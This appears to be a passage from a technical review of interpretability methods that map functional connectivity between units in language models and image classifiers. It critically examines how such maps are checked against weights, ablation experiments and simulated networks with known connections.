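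If the input and output weights match, the feature and the neuron should be active on the same tokens. The researchers tested this on Gemma 3 4B, a more recent Google model, with a transcoder of about 262,000 features per layer. They chose 43 feature-neuron pairs from each of seven layers, all with an output direction similarity of at least 0.8. The similarity of their input directions could range from 0.30 to 1.00.

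For each of the 238 features that fired more than 50 times on about 20,000 tokens, they measured how well the neuron's activation predicted whether the feature would fire. The median AUROC was 0.977, but 29.0% of the neuron-feature pairs scored below 0.7. Most pairs were either very good matches or poor ones.

The input weights explain most of the difference. Rescaling the paper's figures to AUC gives the following medians.

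| Similarity of input directions | Pairs | Median AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 to 0.50 | 29 | 0.61 |
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 15 | 0.66 |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 35 | 0.98 |
| 0.85 to 1.00 | 119 | 0.998 |

The 29.0% therefore reflects what happens when a researcher matches units mainly by their output weights. It is not the failure rate of neuron features, which must match on both input and output weights. Output weights determine a unit's effect when it is active, but input weights largely determine when it is active. Depth may matter too, since the median was 0.555 in layer 10 and at least 0.98 in all four tested layers from layer 20 onwards.

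Even a feature that closely matches a neuron can fire at a different rate. At layer 22, a typical neuron feature fired about a third as often as its neuron, counting the neuron as active only when it was among the 32 strongest. A correlation map built from the features would therefore differ somewhat from one built from the neurons, even if every feature's direction matched its neuron's.

Activity can also match when the weights do not. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied features that respond to a token's position within a line of text, which helps a model predict line breaks. Seven of the eight clearest features at layer 20 followed the response of a neuron with a matching encoder. The eighth had a broader response that correlated above 0.7 with 462 neurons. None of them had a similar encoder direction, so matching by activity alone would have produced hundreds of plausible but incorrect candidates.

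The study's result for maps of transcoder features is more worrying. The researchers compared the transcoder with the original MLP using the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes in response to a tiny change in each input at a given token. At layer 22, the two Jacobians had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. The neuron features alone achieved the same score, while all the other features together reached about 0.05. Most of the transcoder's features may therefore help reproduce the MLP's output without matching how the MLP computes it. A line between two such features can mislead readers about the model even if it describes the transcoder accurately. However, the Jacobian only covers tiny changes, and the researchers did not check whether the features also fail to match the MLP under larger interventions.

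Their evidence from repeated training is more mixed. They trained pairs of transcoders from different random starting points and counted the features that appeared in both. In transcoders with about 256,000 features, a fixed number of which could be active at once, some 20,400 features recurred, and 12,600 of those were neuron features. In a second kind of transcoder, which gives each feature its own activation threshold, about 67,000 features recurred. It had only 13,000 neuron features in total, so at least four-fifths of the recurring features were not neuron features. Whether a transcoder's stable features are mostly neuron features therefore depends on the training method.

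One response is to build maps from neurons, whose weights are part of the original model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that about 100 MLP neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement. Using neurons avoids the error that a replacement model introduces, but a single neuron may still respond to several unrelated things. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their highest activations, but harder to interpret across their full activation range.

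### Claims that combine structure and function

Neuroscientists have long compared the brain's wiring, or structure, with its functional connectivity, and several recent studies apply the same terms to artificial networks. In these studies, "structure" doesn't always refer to the weights.

In *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, Deng and Jin drew separate maps for the MLP layers of two Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. Each layer had 16,384 transcoder features, and they linked features that were active together in a million tokens of educational web text. They report that both models have four properties of cortical networks: small-world topology, communities, scale-free hubs and structural-functional dissociation. In a small-world network, a unit's neighbours tend to be connected to one another, and a few steps lead from any unit to any other. Scale-free hubs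 are a few units with far more connections than most.

In brain research, structural-functional dissociation means that the wiring differs from the pattern of joint activity. Deng and Jin's abstract lists it as a finding but doesn't define it or give a value. The abstract describes only co-activation networks, and no weights connect features in the same layer, so measuring dissociation would require a second graph, perhaps one based on the similarity of directions or on links to other layers. We cannot tell whether the result concerns the model's weights without knowing what that second graph was.

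The small-world result also needs a suitable null model, because strong correlations can make triangles unavoidable. If A correlates at 0.9 with both B and C, then B and C must correlate at 0.62 or more, so a map with a threshold of 0.6 must also have a line between B and C. Random graphs with the same number of lines lack this constraint, so a correlation map will look unusually clustered in comparison even if the network has no interesting wiring. *A Path Already Walked* recommends matching the number of lines, but a fair null model should also use only correlations that can occur together.

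Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, cluster sparse autoencoder features into 270 "parcels" according to how strongly the features respond to different tasks, then estimate directed links between parcels in different layers. They interpret joint activity among parcels within this structure, noting that functional coupling alone doesn't establish directed influence. This is a sensible precaution, and can rule out links that run backwards through the layers. But the parcels were themselves defined by activity, so agreement between the functional and directed graphs would be weaker evidence than agreement between graphs whose units were chosen in some other way.

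A combined measure has a practical use in pruning. In *Artificial Structure Function Search*, Illeperuma, Pina and colleagues (2026) try to remove units from image classifiers while preserving the functional connectivity of the output layer. They define the connectivity of two output units as the cosine similarity of their activations over a set of images, which is like Pearson correlation without subtracting the averages.

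The researchers use the map to extract the main pattern of variation across the output units, once for correctly classified images and once for incorrectly classified ones. The difference between the two patterns represents what accompanies a correct answer. They then score each unit in the earlier layers by how well its weights line up with this difference, and remove the lowest-scoring units. Finally, they freeze what remains of the earlier layers and retrain only the output layer.

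The abstract describes networks that can recover their original accuracy after losing 70% of their parameters. This happened in two of the six cases in the main comparison.

| Network and image collection | Accuracy lost at 70% sparsity (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| LeNet300_100, MNIST | 0 |
| Conv6Net, CIFAR-10 | 0 |
| Conv2Net, CIFAR-100 | 3.55 |
| Conv2Net, CIFAR-10 | 7.74 |
| Conv6Net, CIFAR-100 | 18.59 |
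| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 20.46 |

The losses were still smaller than those of three competing methods in most of the comparisons, although one competitor lost only 5.05 points with Conv2Net on CIFAR-10. On BERT, an older language model, the method did better than random pruning but was only competitive with criteria based on weight size. Functional connectivity may be a useful guide to pruning, but these results don't isolate its contribution, because the score used to select units also includes their weights. A more direct test would prune two copies of a network to the same size, preserve the functional map in only one, and compare their accuracy.

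### Correcting weights with co-activation

Mixing weights with activations is often a good way to find the important links. Ameisen and colleagues did this in *Circuit Tracing* to filter out interference. Let a(i) be the activation of a source feature, a(j) that of its target, and V(i,j) the virtual weight between them. Their first corrected weight, expected residual attribution, is

ERA(i,j) = V(i,j) × E[ a(i) × 1(a(j) > 0) ]

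Here E means the average over tokens, and the last term is 1 when the target is active and 0 when it isn't. The result is the average amount that the source contributes on tokens where the target fires, with every other token counted as zero. This favours targets that fire often, so they also used a target-weighted version:

TWERA(i,j) = V(i,j) × E[ a(i) a(j) ] / E[ a(j) ]

The fraction is the source's average activation, with the most weight on tokens where the target is strongest. Suppose a target is active on 100 tokens, always with an activation of 1, and has three possible sources.

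| Source | Virtual weight | Activation on the target's 100 tokens | Corrected weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | never active | 0 |
| Q | 1 | 5 on two tokens | 0.1 |
| R | 0.05 | 10 on 80 tokens | 0.4 |

The correction removes P, which has the largest virtual weight but never contributes while the target is active. It also moves R to the top, although R's virtual weight is one-twentieth of Q's. The extremely small weights that Ameisen and colleagues warn about can rise in the ranking this way. R may be the most important of the three, since small contributions on many tokens add up, but it ranks first almost entirely because of co-activation.

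The formula also misses successful inhibition. If a source has a strong negative weight to its target and always prevents it from firing, the two are never active together, so the corrected weight is zero.

The main difficulty in checking a functional map against corrected weights is that they contain the same information as the map. For a single target, E[a(j)] is the same for every source, so the corrected weight is proportional to the virtual weight times the average product of the two activations. This would be true even if the virtual weights were random numbers, unrelated to which features fire together. In that case, if the logarithms of the virtual weights and of the average products had equal variance, the logarithm of the corrected weight would correlate at 0.71 with that of the average product, and the two graphs would appear to agree even though the weights provided no support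 for the map.

Using different texts for the correction would remove only the shared sampling noise. A fair check compares the functional map with the uncorrected virtual weights and applies the correction afterwards. For instance, a researcher can test whether co-active pairs have larger virtual weights than pairs formed by shuffling the features within each layer. Interference obscures the relationship, so the test may find little or no difference, but a positive result would be evidence from the weights themselves.

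### Networks with few weights to read

Another way to reduce interference is to train a model while holding most of its weights at exactly zero. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this with small transformers trained on Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

Zeros make products of weights much easier to interpret. Suppose a stream has 1,000 entries, one unit writes to five of them, and a later unit reads from five. If the entries are chosen at random, there is a 97.5% chance that the two units share no entries, which makes the product of their weights exactly zero. Most pairs of units therefore have no direct link, unlike in an ordinary transformer.

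The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. They removed units by fixing each one's activation at its average value, and continued as long as the remaining units could still do the task to a set standard. On average across the tasks, the circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those found in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

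One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 units and 9 connections. One early neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. Gao and colleagues could follow each step by reading the weights. The circuit still worked when they ablated the rest of the model, and the model failed at the task when they ablated only the circuit.

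Even here, the weights showed only which connections exist. Finding the few that matter for closing a string also required activations and ablations. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and they had difficulty keeping the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. A sparse model is also a different network from the commercial model that someone may want to understand.

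*sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* describes a way to make the replacement model sparse while leaving the original model unchanged. Each transcoder feature depends on only a few earlier ones, so the connections form a much smaller graph. The early results are moderately encouraging, but the sparse transcoder relies on an ordinary, densely connected one to determine which features should be active.

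## Testing the map by intervening on the network

The weights show which connections a network has, but not which ones affect its behaviour on a given text. To find that out, a researcher has to change something inside the network while it runs and record what happens. Such an experiment can test the lines on an inferred map only if the researcher records the right thing. Many published experiments instead show that some units or groups are important.

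### Units, groups and edges

A researcher tests whether a unit matters by ablating it and measuring how much worse the model performs. They test whether a group matters jointly by ablating all its members at once and comparing the drop in performance with the drops from ablating each member alone. To test whether an edge exists, they change the activation of the unit at one end and record the activation of the unit at the other.

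Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. Suppose an output equals the larger of two activations, A and B, and both are 1. Ablating either unit alone leaves the output at 1, but ablating both reduces it to 0. The pair matters even though neither unit matters alone and they aren't connected. A group can also look important when only one of its units contributes to the output.

Testing an edge from unit i to unit j takes three runs on the same text:

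1. Run the network normally and store every activation.
2. Set unit i to a new value, let all later units recompute, and record unit j.
3. Set unit i to the same new value, but hold every unit between i and j at its stored activation. Record unit j again.

The difference in j between runs 1 and 2 is the **total effect** of i on j. The difference between runs 1 and 3 is the **direct effect**. For example, suppose A feeds B with a weight of 2, B feeds C with a weight of 3, and A also feeds C directly with a weight of 1. Raising A by 1 raises C by 7, 6 through B and 1 directly. If the weight from A to C were −6, the total effect would be zero and the direct effect −6. Direct effects are therefore the right test for a map meant to show direct links, and total effects for a map of influence.

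These tests take only two extra runs per unit for each text. The first run, with unit i changed, gives that unit's total effect on every later unit. The second gives all its direct effects, if the researcher records what each later unit computes and then restores that later unit's stored activation before passing it on. The map of GPT-2 described earlier has 9,216 units, so testing all of them takes about 18,000 extra runs per text.

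In a transformer, almost every unit has some small effect on almost every later one, so a non-zero effect is weak evidence for a line on the map. A better test compares the effect along each line with the effect between two similarly active units, from the same two layers, that the map doesn't connect. If the effects along the lines aren't larger, the map carries no information about influence between those layers.

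### Whether a unit matters

Ablating a unit changes nothing if the unit is already at zero. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) gives an example. Bal trained a tiny network to compress 32 known features into eight numbers and then reconstruct them. The network represented 22 of the features well and dropped the other ten. Bal then trained sparse autoencoders on the eight numbers and matched each known feature to the autoencoder feature with the most similar decoder direction. An absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 counted as a match, so nearly opposite directions also qualified.

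To test the matches, Bal presented each known feature by itself and ablated its match. In a well-trained autoencoder, all 22 known features had a successful match, and a typical ablation moved the intended output more than 100 times as much as the other outputs. But two of the 22 ablations had no effect, despite similarities above 0.999, because the matched features had never fired. The same thing happened for 3 of 18 successful matches in a deliberately poor autoencoder.

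The paper's abstract gives a much higher figure, up to 77%. This comes from an earlier run in which 17 of 22 pairs had no effect, but most of those pairs fell below the 0.90 threshold, so they were never successful matches.

All five failures in the later run have the same cause. The tiny network had stored some pairs of known features in opposite directions along one line, and the autoencoder used a single feature for each pair. That feature's activation cannot be negative, so it fired for one member of the pair and never for the other. A comparison that accounted for sign would have rejected all five matches. The result is mainly a warning against ignoring sign, but it also shows why researchers should report how often a unit fires during an ablation test. Otherwise, readers can't tell an inactive unit from an active one that has no effect.

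Bal could still change the output for the unmatched member of each pair by forcing the autoencoder feature to a negative value. The feature is never negative on its own, so this shows that its direction can affect the output but doesn't show what the network uses that direction for.

A test on GPT-2 small used 83 concepts, each with eight texts about it and eight not about it. Only seven concepts had a match above a lower threshold of 0.5, and one of those matches never fired. One failure in seven is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from under 1% to nearly 60%. A single feature was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, which is more worrying for anyone who labels units by their closest match.

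Maps can also suggest which units to ablate. Zheng and colleagues looked for hubs, the units with the strongest overall correlations to the rest of their layer. For two Qwen2.5 models, they averaged their maps over a large collection of text and listed the top 50 units. Nearly 40 of these were hubs on every text.

They then set 1% of the units in a middle layer to zero at every token and measured accuracy on MMLU. Ablating the hubs lowered accuracy by 45.4%, 57.5%, 61.6%, 66.6% and 69.8% in models with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Ablating random units lowered it by less than 1%. In all five models, ablating the units with the highest activations lowered it by at least 20%, but by less than ablating the hubs did.

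These percentages are probably relative to each model's original score. A model that starts at 80% and loses 69.8% of its score ends at about 24%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. If the ablated models were guessing, the hubs are clearly vital, but we can infer little from the scores about what the hubs do.

The hubs are not just the units with the highest activations, because ablating those units gave a different result. But the hubs' correlations could still come from very large activations on a few tokens. Suppose that several units reach 1,000 on the same token and stay near zero on the other 499. They will correlate almost perfectly with one another, and noticeably with any other unit whose activation on that token is unusual. Their average activation is only about 2, so a ranking by average would place them below a unit that stays at 3, but setting them to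 zero would remove a very large signal.

Researchers could test this explanation by recomputing the map without the extreme tokens, or by using ranks instead of raw activations. They could also match each hub with a unit that has similar average and peak activation but weaker correlations, and ablate the matched units for comparison. Each list covers 1% of a layer, which is about nine units in the smallest model and 51 in the largest, so a few unusual units could matter.

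Ablating the hubs would not test the map's edges, even with a perfect control for activation. The units are entries of one hidden state, so no weights connect them. Redrawing every edge at random while preserving each unit's total connection strength would leave the same hubs, and ablating them would have the same result.

Zheng and colleagues also varied single units. In the smallest model, varying one unit changed answers to science and engineering questions 3.57 times as often as answers to social science questions. Because they found this unit by searching through many, the ratio would probably be smaller on new questions.

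### Whether a group matters jointly

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) ran an early test of groups of neurons in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*. They built two graphs for each of several image classifiers. One linked neurons by their weights, as Filan and colleagues had done. The other linked neurons by the squared Spearman correlation between their activations, recorded before negative values were set to zero. They applied spectral clustering to both graphs and split each cluster by layer, so every group they tested lay within a single layer.

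They lesioned each group by setting all the weights into and out of its neurons to zero, then measured the fall in accuracy on images they had not used to build the graphs. For comparison, they lesioned 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer, the minimum needed for a single group to reach the usual 0.05 significance threshold.

To combine the results across groups, the researchers converted each group's rank among its controls into a percentile p, with low values for the most damaging groups. They then averaged −log p. If the groups were no different from random ones, this Fisher statistic would be about 0.98. They also calculated an average effect, which is 1 when the groups do as much damage as their controls and higher when they do more. The table gives the results for clusters drawn from the whole network.

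| Network and images | Fisher statistic, weights | Fisher statistic, correlations | Average effect, weights | Average effect, correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 2.13 | 1.46 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.29 | 1.73 | 0.84 | 1.08 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 1.40 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.89 | 1.21 | 1.13 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 1.30 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

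All the Fisher statistics are above 0.98, but six of the ten average effects are below 1. The two measures can differ because the Fisher statistic gives much more weight to a few very damaging groups. If half the groups did more damage than all their controls and the other half did less than all of theirs, the statistic would be about 1.86. Clustering therefore found more groups of high importance than chance would, but the typical group was often no more important than a random one.

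Hod and colleagues found important clusters using either correlations or weights alone, with no clear difference between the two kinds of graph. Their experiment therefore gives no reason to prefer either one. It also can't test the lines inside a cluster, because each cluster lay within one layer. The random groups used for comparison weren't matched for activity, so differences in activity could explain some of the clusters' importance.

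The clusters did not specialise in particular classes of image either. If a cluster recognised dogs, lesioning it should harm accuracy on dogs more than on other classes. But in every network and with both kinds of graph, the damage from lesioning clusters varied less between classes, on average, than the damage from lesioning random groups.

Groups of sparse autoencoder features allow a more specific test, because researchers can try to change a model's answer in a predictable way. Deng, Hu and colleagues did this with Gemma 2 2B in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025). For each prompt, they kept the five most active features at each token in each layer. They connected two features in adjacent layers if their activations correlated above 0.9 across the prompt's tokens. They then removed features that fire on more than 1% of ordinary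 text and treated each set of features still linked as a group.

Sparse features can easily pass even a correlation threshold of 0.9 on a short prompt. If two features both fire on the word "China" and nowhere else in the prompt, they correlate at exactly 1, whether or not one influences the other. Since the residual stream carries information forward from layer to layer, features in adjacent layers often respond to the same word.

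The researchers then ablated one group and amplified another. For a question about the capital of China, for example, they might suppress the China group and amplify the Nigeria group. The intervention succeeded if the model answered "Abuja". They could also replace the relation, so that the model gave China's language instead of its capital, or replace both.

| Task | Replacing the concept | Replacing the relation | Replacing both |
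|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transforming verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The results for countries and translation are good evidence that the groups influence the answers, especially because the researchers tested them on prompts worded differently from those that produced the groups. The verb results are much weaker. Replacing the relation worked 81% of the time when the target was a verb's first letter, but never when it was a synonym, an antonym or the past tense. Deng and colleagues suggest that attention heads may handle these last three relations. The verb groups were also less specific, since ablating them reduced accuracy on country facts from 100% to 73%.

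Single features were enough for most of the success on country facts. Using only the most influential feature for each concept or relation, the researchers succeeded 83% of the time with concepts, 83% with relations and 75% with both. The full groups did better, but they also changed the model more. A fairer test would compare each group with the same number of influential features chosen without the map.

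The researchers' selection of groups may also have raised the success rates. They chose and combined groups by hand, with different rules for different tasks, and used prompt-specific groups for the verbs because those worked best. When they repeated the translation task with transcoder features, the success rate was only about 27%. One possible reason is that their autoencoder features describe the whole residual stream, so editing them can overwrite information from any source, while transcoder features cover only what the MLPs add.

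These experiments did not test individual edges, although the map is well suited to such tests. Each edge connects a feature in one layer to a feature in the next, so a researcher could change the earlier feature and see whether the later one changes too. If both features only reflect the word "China" in the residual stream, ablating the earlier one might leave the later one nearly unchanged.

### Communities of attention heads

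Xu asked whether heads that act together form a circuit, a group whose removal harms the model's predictions. Xu used two ordinary language models, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, and a mixture-of-experts model, OLMoE-1B-7B. Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model has many MLPs, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them.

For each of 2,000 texts, Xu recorded the largest share of attention that each head gave to any one token. This measures how focused a head is, but not what it contributes to the residual stream. A head counted as "on" when it was more focused than its own median, so every head was on for half the texts. Xu fitted Ising couplings to these on-off values, grouped the heads into communities by spectral clustering on the absolute values of the couplings, and chose one community to ablate.

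The test, which Xu calls closure, compares the chosen community with five random sets of the same number of heads. It uses three measures:

- **Loss** is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, averaged over texts.
- **Accuracy** is the share of texts on which the correct token is the most likely one.
- **Target logit** is the model's raw score for the correct token before it converts scores into probabilities.

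A community passed if removing it raised loss and lowered the other two measures, and if at least one of these effects differed clearly from the controls. Some texts were natural, and others were synthetic sequences with a repeating pattern for the model to continue.

| Model and texts | Heads removed | Change in loss | Average change in loss, controls | Change in target logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
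| OLMo, synthetic | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 | −1.57 |
| Pythia, synthetic | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 | −0.64 |
| OLMo, natural | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 | −4.88 |
| Pythia, natural | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 | −3.00 |
| OLMoE, natural, texts used to find the group | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 | −1.52 |
| OLMoE, natural, other texts | 22 | −1.25 | −0.20 | +0.24 |

Xu counts the OLMoE test as a failure and the four tests on ordinary models as passes, though the 25-head Pythia community passed only weakly. The results support the conclusion that co-activation can suggest circuits but cannot confirm them. But the four passes are less certain than they appear.

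The five controls are too few to give a rank-based p-value below 1/6. They were also selected differently across tests. In both synthetic tests, Xu drew them from the same layers as the community, and the community differed from them by 1.2 to 2.7 standard deviations on every measure. For natural text, Xu describes only random sets of heads from outside the community. The ten heads in OLMo's community all come from the model's first two layers, while a random set of ten would include fewer than one head from those layers on average.

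The OLMo community was 36 to 51 standard deviations from these controls, but part of that gap may only reflect the greater influence of early layers. The same problem applies to Pythia, whose nine heads come from its first four layers. Comparing the communities with random heads from early layers would show how much of each gap is due to layer position.

Matching by layer can also leave few heads to draw controls from. OLMo's synthetic community contains five of the 16 heads in the first layer, leaving only 11 for the controls. Two random sets of five from these 11 share 2.3 heads on average, so the five controls are not very different from one another.

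Xu's choice of which community to test depended more on labels than on the chosen number of clusters. Xu had labelled heads by where they direct their attention, such as to the previous token, and also preferred communities whose labelled heads shared a label. The labels don't depend on how much damage removing a head does, but heads with a strong, recognisable attention pattern may be more important than average. The controls should therefore include heads with the same labels from outside the community, to test whether clustering adds anything. The method also isn't fully unsupervised if it needs labels to choose which community to test.

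In the synthetic test, OLMo got only about 20 of the 2,000 texts right (1%) before the ablation and five afterwards. Its initial loss was 9.47, whereas guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens, a typical vocabulary for a model of this kind, would give about 10.8. It is hard to find the circuit for a task in a model that can barely do the task. After the ablation, the loss was 11.33, worse than guessing evenly, which suggests general disruption. Xu notes that removing the five heads did slightly more damage than removing all 16 in the layer, and treats this as a sign that the five account for nearly all of the layer's effect, but the comparison is difficult to interpret when the model performs so poorly to begin with.

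The communities also depended heavily on the texts. In the same model, those found on synthetic and natural text had an adjusted Rand index of at most 0.15. For the two ordinary models, mutual information, a simpler measure of association, matched the labels about twice as well as the Ising couplings did.

On natural text, OLMoE's communities showed almost no agreement with the labels, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.006. Xu suspected that different experts might produce different patterns of co-activation, so he divided the texts into four sets by which experts they used and fitted a separate map to each. On one set of 637 texts, the index rose to 0.191. The highest value from ten random divisions was 0.151, so the improvement is probably not due only to trying four maps.

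Removing the 22-head community found on those 637 texts nevertheless lowered loss, and lowered it even more on the other texts. Xu concludes that the heads mostly add noise, which fits the results on the other texts, where all three measures improved. On the 637 texts, though, accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points, well within the range of the controls, and the target logit fell by 1.52. The paper describes the fall in the logit as an effect in the wrong direction, but by the paper's own criteria it is damage.

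Average loss can fall even when a model becomes worse at the texts it handled well. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 on one text and 0.0001 on another, for an average loss of 4.95. If an ablation changes these probabilities to 0.25 and 0.001, the average loss falls to 4.15, although the model may now get the first text wrong. A change that only makes a model less confident can therefore look like an improvement when many of its confident predictions are wrong. The random ablations also lowered loss on natural text in all three models, so the lower loss in OLMoE does not necessarily mean that the model would be better without these heads.

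Xu also tested earlier versions of the models, saved during training. Xu again compared groups of heads with five controls, but this time chose the groups by their attention pattern at the end of training. After 2 billion tokens of training, the OLMo heads that would become first-token heads gave the first token almost no special attention, yet removing them lowered accuracy by 6.1 standard deviations more than removing random heads did. In Pythia after 1 billion tokens, the previous-token heads already had a strong attention pattern, but removing them lowered loss and left accuracy almost unchanged. A head's attention pattern is therefore not a reliable sign of its importance.

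All of these tests concern groups. A researcher could test an edge between two heads in different layers by changing the earlier head's output and recording how the later head's attention changes.

### Compensation by later layers

A small effect after an ablation does not always mean that the ablated unit was unimportant. Later units may take over its work. Suppose that B fires only when A is weak, and that C adds the two:

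B = max(0, 1 − A)

C = A + B

When A is 1, B is 0 and C is 1. Ablating A raises B to 1, so C stays at 1. The total effect of A on C is zero, even though a weight connects them. Holding B at its stored activation of 0 while ablating A makes C fall to 0, which reveals the direct effect.

Compensation can also happen without a backup unit, because models rescale the residual stream before passing it to each layer. Suppose the stream contains two perpendicular contributions with lengths 3 and 4, so its total length is 5. Rescaling divides both by 5, giving 0.6 and 0.8. If a researcher removes the contribution of length 3, the total length falls to 4, and the remaining contribution becomes 4/4 = 1. Later layers then receive it 25% more strongly, although the unit that produced it did not change.

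Removing the nine heads from Pythia lowered the target logit on natural text by 3.00 and accuracy from 27.9% to 21.1%, but raised loss by only 0.05. Xu proposes that later layers compensated by rebuilding enough of the missing output to keep the overall prediction stable. That is possible, but these three measures can't establish it. The target logit can fall without any change in the prediction, because subtracting 3 from every token's logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Accuracy could also fall while average loss stayed about the same, if some texts became harder to predict and others became easier.

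A researcher can check for compensation by recording later units before and after the ablation. If some of them contribute more to the correct token afterward, ablating them together with the original group should do much more damage than ablating either alone. Another check is to hold later units at the activations recorded before the ablation. If they were compensating, the damage should grow because they can no longer respond.

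Someone who wants to prune a unit should measure its total effect, including any compensation, because they need to know what happens after the rest of the network has responded. But a unit can be safe to remove and still have a strong direct connection to another unit.

### Activations outside the normal range

Ablation can also make a unit look more important than it is. Suppose A always lies between 9 and 11 and feeds C with a weight of 1. Setting A to zero lowers C by about 10, while A's normal variation moves C by at most about 1 in either direction. If later units have never received such a low value of C, they may respond in ways that would not occur on any real text. The damage then reflects the unusual value of C as well as the loss of any information A carried.

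Correlation doesn't depend on a unit's average activation, but setting the unit to zero removes that average, so a correlation map and an ablation can give conflicting results even if both are accurate. The hubs that Zheng and colleagues ablated might be important partly because they supply a nearly constant signal that later layers depend on.

Xu acknowledges that setting heads to zero is a harsh intervention, and that the contrast between OLMoE and the ordinary models might reverse under a gentler one. Random controls account for the general harshness of ablation, but not for differences between units whose activations are normally far from zero and those whose activations are usually near it.

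Researchers can make the change less extreme in several ways:

- **Mean ablation** replaces a unit's activation with its average. In the example above, this would change C by at most 1. But a sparse feature that is 10 on a tenth of the tokens and 0 on the rest has an average of 1, a value it never takes.
- **Swapping activations** replaces a unit's activation with one from another text, so the unit always takes a value that really occurs. It can still create unusual combinations, such as a feature for Peru alongside other features for Asia. Taking a whole group's activations from the same text preserves the combinations inside the group, but not those with the rest of the network.
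- **Small changes** keep the network close to its normal state, but they can miss a unit that influences others only after crossing a threshold.

Setting activations to zero is less of a problem for some units. Most sparse autoencoder features are zero on most tokens, so switching one off gives it a value it often has anyway. Networks trained with dropout, including the CIFAR-10 classifiers that Hod and colleagues lesioned, also ran with some units missing during training. But dropout removes units at random, so removing a whole cluster of related neurons at once may still create conditions unlike those in training.

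Correcting for compensation can make this problem worse. Removing A while holding later units at their stored activations puts the network in a state that might never occur on real text, because A is absent but every other unit has the activation it had when A was present. A direct effect is therefore more convincing if it persists when A is set to several values taken from real texts than if it appears only when A is set to zero.

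## Trying the methods on systems whose connections are known

Researchers can check the connections in one map by reading weights and ablating units, but these checks don't measure how often the mapping method makes mistakes. To measure that, researchers can run the method on a system whose connections are known and compare its map with the actual connections. They then have to give reasons to expect similar accuracy on a network whose connections are unknown.

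The score applies to another system only if the two systems are alike in whatever causes the method's errors. Suppose a method finds 90% of real connections and wrongly accepts 5% of unconnected pairs, whatever the system. If a quarter of the pairs in a test network are connected, about 86% of the connections it reports will be real. If only 1% are connected, as in the earlier example of 1,000 units, 15% will be real, and if 0.1% are connected, fewer than 2% will be. In practice, the error rates also vary between systems. Das and Fiete changed them just by strengthening the connections in their simulated ring.

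### Simulated brain scans

The best-known test of this kind is NetSim, which Smith and colleagues (2011) introduced in *Network modelling methods for FMRI*. They chose the connections in networks of 5 to 50 brain regions, simulated each region's activity, and converted it into the noisy signal that a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner would record. fMRI detects changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity by several seconds. They made 28 versions with different complications, each with 50 simulated people, and tried a wide range of methods on each person's scan separately.

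The best methods for finding which regions were connected included partial correlation, a regularised form of it that shrinks weak estimates, and several methods that search for the directed graph that best explains the data. Ordinary correlation was often reasonably successful. Methods that relied on which region became active first did very badly, because the blood response is slow and its delay varies between regions. With almost every method, the direction of a connection was much harder to identify than its presence.

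The most damaging complication was drawing the regions in the wrong places, so that each recorded signal mixed the activity of several true regions. Language models have a similar problem when one neuron or feature responds to several unrelated things.

A more recent method does much better than chance on nearly all of these simulations. *Learning Networked Dynamical Systems via Neural ODE-Based Graph Structure Inference* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives every possible directed connection an adjustable strength. A small neural network then estimates how fast each region's activity is changing, using the region's own activity and the signals that arrive through its connections. Training adjusts the network and the connection strengths together to predict the recordings, while penalizing the total connection strength.

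The method averaged an AUROC of 0.96 and an AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) of 0.90 across 27 of the 28 simulations, excluding one in which the connections differ between people. SCOTCH, the only other method that Sun and colleagues tried on NetSim, averaged 0.84 and 0.56. They did not run partial correlation on NetSim, and their scores are hard to compare with the 2011 results because they fitted one graph to all the recordings in a simulation rather than a separate graph to each person's scan.

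Twenty of the 27 simulations have only five regions, which makes the average look better than it would for larger networks. Five regions have 20 possible directed connections, so if five of them are real, a random ranking gets an AUPRC of about 0.25. The table shows how the method's scores vary with the conditions.

| Simulation | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Five regions, ten-minute scans | 1.00 | 1.00 |
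| Five regions, five-minute scans | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Five regions, two-and-a-half-minute scans | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Fifty regions, ten-minute scans | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Five regions, only one with a strong outside input | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Five regions, connection strengths that change during the scan | 0.87 | 0.57 |

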